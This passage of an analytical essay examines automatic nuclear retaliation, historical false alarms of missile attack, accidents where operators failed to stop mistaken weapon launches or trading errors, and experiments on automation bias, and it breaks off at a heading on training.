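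Analysts disagree about whether this delegation is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats it as a new development. It could help mobile launchers that lose contact with the capital, and counter South Korean plans for precision strikes on the leadership. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only puts an existing arrangement in writing. The 2022 law supports 38 North's view, since someone other than Kim would already have to carry out a strike that follows the loss of the command system.

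The wording of that law is also worrying because a command system can be "in danger" without a nuclear explosion or the death of a leader. A conventional missile that hit a communications bunker might meet the condition, and so might a false report of such a strike.

### Whether the trade is worth making

Automatic retaliation may prevent some deliberate attacks, but it can also start a war by mistake. Let *a₀* be the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack without the system, *a₁* the chance with it, and *f* the yearly chance that the system launches when there has been no attack. If a war does equal harm however it starts, the system helps only when

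*a₀ − a₁ > f*

In an invented example, the system cuts the yearly chance of attack from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent but adds a 0.3 per cent chance of a false launch. The total yearly risk rises to 1.1 per cent, so the country is safer without the system. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one war would be about 42.5 per cent with the system and 39.5 per cent without it. If the false-launch risk were 0.1 per cent, the yearly total would fall to 0.9 per cent and the system would be worth having.

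An automatic retaliation system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. If the system is secret, the chance of attack stays at 1.0 per cent, and any risk of a false launch adds to the danger. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the years when it had most reason to fear an attack, though the system could still have reassured Soviet leaders. Belyakov's proposal did include telling the adversary. An announcement that the enemy only half believes might give half the benefit, 0.1 percentage points in this example, while the risk of a false launch stays the same.

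The harm may not be equal. A person who survives an attack might decide not to retaliate, which would save lives in the other country. If a full exchange scores 100 for harm, an unanswered attack scores 50, and people would retaliate four times out of five, then the average harm from an attack is 90 with people in charge and 100 with the machine. The system would then break even at a false-launch risk of 0.1 per cent instead of 0.2. The assumption of equal harm can also fail in the system's favour. If a false launch did half as much harm as a deliberate attack, perhaps because the enemy held back most of its weapons, a risk of 0.3 per cent would count as 0.15 and the system would pass the original test.

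Switching the system on only in a crisis would reduce the risk of a false launch, but that risk could still exceed the benefit. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis". Suppose that the system is on for a tenth of the year and still prevents most of the attacks it would have prevented if always on, for a benefit of 0.15 percentage points. If false launches were equally likely at any time, the added risk would be only 0.03 points. But if two-thirds of the year-round risk falls in those weeks, the added risk is 0.2 points, which is more than the benefit.

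The safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose the chance of a false explosion reading is one in 1,000 and the chance of a dead link to headquarters is one in 100. If the two faults are unrelated, they coincide once in 100,000 times. But an accidental nuclear explosion at a base near the capital could cause both. An earthquake might also shake the sensors and cut the cables, although it would produce no radiation or nuclear flash. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* treats a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental war between Russia and the United States. How serious that route is depends largely on whether a crew can still refuse to launch.

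Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but the inequality shows which countries would gain most from an automatic trigger. A country with submarines hidden at sea already makes retaliation likely, so a trigger can't reduce the chance of attack by much, and even a small risk of a false launch outweighs the benefit. The case is better for a country with a small arsenal under a single leader whom an enemy might kill with one strike. But such a country probably also has fewer satellites and radars to recognise a false alarm. Its rivals may respond by automating their own retaliation, which would add a second risk of false launch that neither government controls.

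## Whether people have caught false alarms of nuclear attack

An automatic trigger is only as safe as the warnings it acts on, and warning systems have often reported attacks that weren't happening. As far as the public record shows, people recognised every such mistake before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. They usually did so by comparing the alarm with a second source of information and finding that the two disagreed, which is less dramatic than popular accounts suggest.

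### How often the alarm went off

The best public figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated after two false alarms in June 1980. Four American command posts shared the work of assessing warnings: NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

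When the sensors picked up something odd, duty officers at these posts held a *missile display conference* by telephone. If an attack seemed possible, they moved to a *threat assessment conference*, which brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president.

Between January 1979 and June 1980 the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day. Most concerned changes to the sensors or natural events that resembled a rocket's heat in satellite data. They held another 147 conferences, about two a week, over detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

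Two of those four alarms began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Oregon coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. William Odom, the White House military adviser, was on the phone call about the alarm. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that the duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and the defense secretary into an emergency call. The officer didn't do so because no second radar had confirmed the launch. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

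In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes. By then Strategic Air Command (SAC) had changed its readiness, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had begun to roll.

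### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles already in flight. Engineers had been testing software with a simulated attack, and the data had somehow reached the live display. The computers passed the warning automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

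Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Nothing on NORAD's display immediately revealed the mistake. But the Pentagon and SAC also received some sensor data directly, and within a minute officers there noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that the officers settled the matter in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but the word "no" was probably left out by mistake.

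By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, but Brown told Carter that none had. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the military's reports, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

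Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. Afterward, the Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the live system without warning, and NORAD got a separate test centre, which began work in September 1980.

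The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet policy, took it more seriously. In a 1979 State Department memo, he pointed out that such alarms were not rare and that Washington would also worry if a Soviet false alarm sent up a dozen planes.

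### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, quickly reaching 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. Even so, within two minutes of the first warning, SAC sent its bomber and tanker crews to start their aircraft's engines, because its instructions required this after any indication of an attack.

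The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. According to Brown's account to Carter, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display then showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first warning. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly all landed.

The officers had good reasons to doubt the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and screens at different command posts showed different numbers. Brown wrote that the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning, yet it took 32 minutes to end the conference and another minute to end SAC's alert.

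The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say this was to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the move also led Pacific Command to send up its own airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so the staff there couldn't see what they were sending.

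On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error and find the fault, and the error returned. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the backup centre's 2,020. The officers began a display conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the president's command plane didn't move this time, but some SAC crews again started their engines. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display.

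The military then changed both the equipment and the rules. NORAD removed missile numbers from the test message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC would now raise its readiness only if NORAD had medium or high confidence in a warning or the sensors confirmed it directly, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The summary Brzezinski forwarded to Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) describes a permanent secure telephone connection that would let officers override a false computer warning sooner.

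The best-known story about these alarms has no certain date. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defense secretary, writes in his memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

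The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, although another version of the same article, Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), appears to put it in November. The hour and the numbers fit June better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and SAC's count went from 200 to 2,020. But Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which were the cause only in November, so his memoir may combine the two incidents. On either date, officers at the command posts already doubted the attack while Brzezinski was preparing to recommend a response.

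### Soviet alarms

On 13 January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East, demonstrating the system to a visiting Communist Party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The computer sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. Officers at the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 there was a similar alarm when the system treated the path of an American missile, meant for calibration, as a real attack. Podvig, who collected these cases, notes that neither alarm triggered the retaliation procedure.

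In the mid-1970s, a fault sent a combat alert order to the command centres of the Soviet missile forces. One of the roughly thirty centres put its unit on alert. The others recognised the mistake and ignored the order, although standard procedure was to obey it.

A 29-in-30 success rate sounds good, but it would be a poor safeguard if one failure were enough for disaster. If each of thirty centres had an independent one-in-thirty chance of obeying a false order, the chance that at least one would obey is

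*1 − (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 64 per cent*

A launch required more than an alert. It also required the preliminary command and a launch order from the leadership. Still, the incident suggests that stopping a false order at its source is safer than relying on every recipient to disobey it.

### What Petrov did

The most famous false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, when relations between Moscow and Washington were very tense. A speech released by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that detecting preparations for a nuclear strike had been a main KGB objective since 1981. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites, which the military had formally accepted for service only nine months earlier.

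A computer reported one missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more, enough to produce a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But operators could also look at the picture from the satellites' sensors, and it didn't confirm the launches. Petrov reported to the army command centre that the alarm was false.

Petrov said he doubted the alarm because a sudden American attack seemed unlikely, a real one would have involved far more missiles, and the new system was not yet reliable. A military commission later blamed software that had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

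Podvig thinks that Petrov's report helped, but that others would probably have recognised the mistake anyway. By his account, the computer had probably sent the alarm to the General Staff before Petrov gave an opinion, and such alarms reached it fairly regularly. There is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real. Even if someone had been, the most serious step available at that point was the preliminary command. News reports often credit Petrov with more. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) claims that "only a doubting overnight officer" kept the Soviets from launching a retaliatory strike.

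That conclusion is persuasive, but it assumes that commanders would have followed the procedure. Nobody can test what would have happened that night if the officer had been more trusting and the leadership frightened.

### Yeltsin and the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole, reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres and set off an alarm at a Russian warning radar. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any launched from that site before.

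The day after the Norwegian rocket launch, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used the nuclear briefcase to talk to military leaders during the incident. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. News of the rocket reached a command centre in Moscow, but the surviving accounts don't establish who dismissed the alarm or how quickly. Norway later changed how it announces launches.

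| Alarm | What the machines reported | What moved | Who recognised the mistake, and how | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s, Soviet Union | An order for combat alert | One command centre put its unit on alert | Staff at the other centres, by a check that is unknown | Unknown |
| 13 January 1978, Soviet Union | A missile attack from China | The alarm reached the General Staff | Officers at the army command centre, by a check that is unknown | Ended about 7 minutes before the projected impact |
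| 9 November 1979, United States | A mass Soviet attack | Ten fighters and the president's command plane took off | Duty officers, because the sensors had detected nothing | Doubts within 1 minute, a decision in 6 to 8 |
| 3 June 1980, United States | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | Bomber crews started engines and a Pacific command plane took off | Duty officers, because the sensors had detected nothing and the displays disagreed | Doubts from the start, 33 minutes to end all alerts |
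| 6 June 1980, United States | Up to 2,020 missiles | Bomber crews started engines | NORAD, because the sensors had detected nothing | About 2 minutes, 17 to end the alert |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Several American missiles | The alarm probably reached the General Staff | Petrov, because the satellite picture showed no launch | Uncertain |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | A rocket launched from Norway | The alarm reached a command centre in Moscow | Unknown | Unknown |

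### How likely an alarm is to be real

Petrov's first reason, that a surprise attack was unlikely, can be put into numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in 10 million, the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and it gives a serious false alarm once every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. In 10 million hours there would be one attack on average and 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

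*0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,000*

An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would be right 999 times out of 1,000. The actual American system produced false alarms more often than the one in this example, with four threat assessment conferences in about 13,000 hours.

In a crisis that made an attack 1,000 times likelier, the same 10 million hours would contain 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. The chance that an alarm is real would then be

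*990 / (990 + 1,000) ≈ 50 per cent*

The machine would be as accurate as before, but the probability that its alarm signalled a real attack would be quite different. Even so, 50 per cent is well short of the 90 per cent certainty that leaders would need if a mistaken launch were nine times as bad as a mistaken wait.

A second sensor helps much more than a longer look at the first. Suppose the second sensor also detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms. In the crisis, an alarm that both sensors report is 99 per cent likely to be real, and one that the second sensor doesn't confirm is 1 per cent likely to be real. In peacetime, even an alarm from both would be real only about 9 per cent of the time.

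These figures hold only if the sensors don't share a fault. In June 1980 three command posts displayed missiles at various times, but all the false numbers came from the same NORAD equipment, so three screens provided no more evidence than one. The errors came from a faulty chip and were random, so the screens disagreed and officers became suspicious. If the fault had sent every post the same plausible attack, the only evidence against it would have been that the sensors detected no missiles.

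### Distrust as a safeguard

Podvig thinks the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems made them safer in one respect. Operators knew that the equipment often failed, so they tended to assume a strange signal was another failure. More reliable equipment could weaken this habit.

The danger depends on how often false alarms occur and how often people believe them. If a system gives one serious false alarm a year and officers wrongly accept one in 1,000, the chance of that mistake is 0.1 per cent a year. A better system might give only one every ten years, but if officers came to accept one in 50, the chance would double to 0.2 per cent a year.

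Mistaken launches could happen even if officers were careful. If false alarms were ten times rarer, an alarm in the crisis example would be 91 per cent likely to be real, just above the 90 per cent threshold. Leaders who followed that threshold would launch, and about one launch in eleven would be a mistake. Better warning would still help by reducing the number of alarms and making real attacks easier to identify, but it would make an independent check more important because operators would have less reason to doubt its alarms.

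Scepticism about the equipment was enough to prevent irreversible steps in these cases, but not the precautions that came before them. On 6 June 1980 everyone at NORAD had reason to suspect the equipment, yet SAC's crews still started their engines because the rule required it. Such precautions can themselves be dangerous if the other side detects them. When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

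Too much distrust of warnings can also be dangerous. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter that repeated false warnings must not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the error, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with false data. A sceptical officer is less of a risk to a state that plans to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating than to one that plans to launch on warning.

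### What the record leaves out

Outsiders know about only some of the alarms. The evidence for the Soviet cases is as thin as the evidence for Soviet launch procedures. The American record is much better but still incomplete. NORAD estimated that computer or communications faults produced false data two or three times a year, but it kept no records of these incidents before June 1980. The government declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025 but withheld what commanders were told to do about future warnings. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980, though without setting off alerts. The other nuclear states have published far less.

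The number of serious cases is also small. If people failed to catch one serious false alarm in ten, they would still have a 48 per cent chance of catching all seven in the table. Their perfect record is therefore compatible with a failure rate that nobody would accept for nuclear weapons. The thousands of routine conferences don't show that the rate is lower, because most concerned events that looked nothing like an attack.

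Survival also biases the record. If one mistake had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it, so people who are able to study the record will tend to find no catastrophic failures, even if the chance of one was high. This bias is weaker for mistakes that people could have survived, such as a single unauthorised launch, so the absence of those is some evidence that the safeguards worked.

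None of these cases tested a president who had been told that an attack was under way and had minutes to decide whether to launch. Officers stopped the American alarms before they reached that stage, and in the Russian case Yeltsin's involvement is doubtful. The record is fairly encouraging about duty officers with access to several sensors, but it has almost no evidence of how leaders would act under launch on warning.

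Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape instead of how they had designed the system. The false alarms might have ended worse if they had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. If each took ten minutes to assess, a half-hour false alarm would overlap with an assessment only about once in 220 times. A crisis is more worrying because it can last for weeks and makes people more likely to believe the alarm.

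### How people have used these cases

Officials first cited the alarms as proof that human control worked. After the November 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the system let human judgement override computer mistakes. After the June 1980 failures, Brown admitted that they "weaken further my confidence" in the computers, but still promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater reached much the same conclusion and expected more false alarms.

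Critics later used the same events to argue that a person in the loop is not enough. The physicist David Wright (2015) warned in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that a bad combination of errors could one day lead to a launch. Others cited false alarms as a reason to take land-based missiles off high alert. Petrov's story, usually told as one officer saving the world, became a popular argument for keeping machines away from launch decisions.

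The documents suggest that human control depends less on heroism than on officers being able to check a computer's warning against other evidence. Petrov could compare the computer's report with a picture, and the American officers could compare NORAD's display with signals that came straight from the sensors. An officer who saw only the computer's conclusion would have had much less evidence to judge it by. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the commander who decides whether the country is under attack separate from the one who responds, because each would have to make a difficult judgement under enormous pressure.

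## Whether operators use the power to stop in time

The officers who caught false nuclear alarms usually had several minutes and a second source of information to check. Air-defence crews and traders often have less time and less information to check against. Official investigators have examined several accidents in which such operators could have stopped a mistaken response, or refused to start it, but didn't. These investigations show in detail what went wrong, but not how often operators fail, because a crew that holds fire in time rarely faces an inquiry. Experiments provide failure rates, though mostly for people who have never operated a weapon.

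### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Writers on automation often blame the ship's combat system, Aegis. Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that Aegis "incorrectly identified the civilian airplane as a military fighter jet" and that the crew trusted it too much to object.

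The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The system's recordings show the plane climbing steadily to 13,500 feet and sending only a civilian identification code. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to judge that themselves.

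As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared, an operator tried to identify it with a device that requests identification signals from aircraft. The device stayed aimed at the same area until someone moved it by hand, and the operator left it there for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a signal from another source, probably a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator mistakenly announced an F-14 fighter. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

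When the plane came within about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting, and eventually yelling, that it was descending towards the ship, though the petty officer's own screen showed it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed the reports to Rogers without checking their own console screen, and later told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers, who was busy with a gun battle against Iranian boats, gave the order to fire when the plane was about 10 miles away.

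The Navy had a reason to clear Aegis, an expensive system that Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* called controversial. But other evidence supports the recordings. The Vincennes's radio warnings to the plane gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, so somebody aboard was reading out the correct figures. A British warship recorded the warnings on the civilian distress frequency. Sailors on another American ship, USS Sides, also saw the plane climbing, and their captain judged it no threat.

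Fogarty concluded that Captain Rogers might have held fire if Aegis had been his only source of information. Kania has better evidence for blaming the complexity of the controls. The large screens Rogers watched couldn't show altitude, and the identification device did not follow the aircraft the operator had selected.

Senior commanders disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one fact would have changed the decision in the time available. In his first public account, Crowe had described the plane as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

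The case suggests that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. No missile could launch until the captain ordered it, but the approval step introduced an error that the machine had not made.

### The Patriots of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews trusted their software when it was wrong and shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people in total.

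One battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew still had to decide whether to launch, and they had about a minute to do it, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary. The Tornado did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to consult anyone. The crew thought a missile was coming at them, so waiting seemed dangerous, but the summary concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

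In the second case, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that wasn't there. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado was lost. To prepare for the apparent attack, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". This removed the last barrier to a launch because the battery was in automatic mode. It fired without any further order, and its interceptors hit the F/A-18.

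The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, operators would see about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the missiles on their screens would be friendly aircraft.

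The board also blamed the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft, which had already performed badly in exercises, and weak links between air-defence units. It conceded that the data were often too poor to establish exact causes. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

Patriot did well against missiles. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Anyone who wants crews to question the software more often therefore has to consider how many real missiles those crews might let through.

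### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against Houthi drones and missiles. Its crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

This accident is a better test of the power to stop, because the crew fired the second missile about a minute after the first. At about the time of the first shot, a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that the supposed missile had a "blue" track, the marking for friendly forces. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to break off, hold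 fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. Others apparently called for a cease-fire, but The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that these calls were ignored or unheard.

The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*.

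Even so, the investigators concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025). The Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain the following month. After the Vincennes, by contrast, Fogarty found that Rogers acted prudently on the information available, and the Navy disciplined nobody. The Navy blacked out much of the Gettysburg report before releasing it, so outsiders can't judge well how far the software or the crew was to blame.

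### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's employees had more time than any of these crews. In late July 2012 a technician at the American trading firm installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The eighth still had an old program that could no longer tell when it had finished filling a customer's order. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence on 1 August:

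- **8:01 a.m.** Knight's computers began sending staff emails about an error in the old program. They sent 97 before the market opened, but nobody had set these messages up as alerts and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Customers' orders reached the eighth server, which began buying and selling without stopping.
- **Soon afterwards.** Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The monitoring program didn't display the account's $2 million limit and couldn't block orders.
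- **During the search for the fault.** Technicians removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old program on those servers too.
- **About 10:15 a.m.** Knight stopped the orders.

By then, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. It had no procedure for shutting down the order router if it malfunctioned, although one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

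| Accident | Who noticed in time | Who could stop it | How | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | One officer suspected an airliner | The captain | By not ordering the shot | About 4 minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Nobody at the battery | The Patriot crew | By not launching | About 1 minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Nobody | The crew and their headquarters | By leaving the launchers on standby | Unclear |
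| Gettysburg's second shot, 2024 | A staff lawyer saw a friendly track | The captain and the admiral | An order to hold fire | About 1 minute before launch |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff received emails but did not act on them | Unclear, since Knight had no procedure | Disconnecting the router | 89 minutes before trading, then 45 during it |

In all five cases, the people who could have stopped the response recognised the mistake too late or not at all. Only Knight also lacked a prepared way to stop. Time was short on the ships and at the batteries, but an extra minute would have helped only if someone had used it to check. Investigators know what went wrong, and a clue that is obvious to them may have been one of dozens on a busy screen at the time.

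### What experiments have found

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of automation error. In an *omission* error, people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. In a *commission* error, they follow the machine's advice even though it is wrong. Shooting down the Tornado was a commission error, and the start of the Knight failure was closer to an omission error. The false altitude report on the Vincennes was neither, because the crew believed a colleague instead of the machine, which was correct.

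In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in 80 students who flew a simple simulated aircraft. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

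Professional experience did not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Nearly all the pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. Similarly, several sailors on the Vincennes remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet before the missiles hit, but it passed that altitude only afterwards, as it fell.

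In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Harder tasks and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected whether people changed their answers.

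More recent studies disagree about how easily people give up a correct judgement. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people images of enemies and civilians and asked them whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, which made their choices considerably less accurate.

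Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found much less deference in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. On average the experts still did better with the AI than without it.

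Qazi and colleagues (2025) found in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that physicians diagnosed less accurately when some of a chatbot's advice was wrong. In their trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases with the chatbot's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. That group scored 73 per cent and the group with sound advice scored 85 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

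The 65 per cent and 7 per cent figures measure different things, so they don't show how much more easily students are swayed than pathologists. The type of evidence probably matters as much as expertise. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memory of a brief image, while a pathologist could look at the tissue again. By that reasoning, even a well-trained radar operator who sees only a symbol labelled "missile" is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the pathologists.

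None of the experiments reproduces a warship under attack. A real crew should do better than students and survey respondents in some respects, because the participants have little training, nothing at stake and no colleague to ask for help. But a crew may die if it wrongly holds fire, which gives it a stronger reason to accept a label of "hostile" than a participant who would only lose a few points. Crews could therefore defer to the computer more often than participants did. The experiments are good evidence that the tendency exists, but we can't reliably estimate from them how strong it would be in combat.

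### Training

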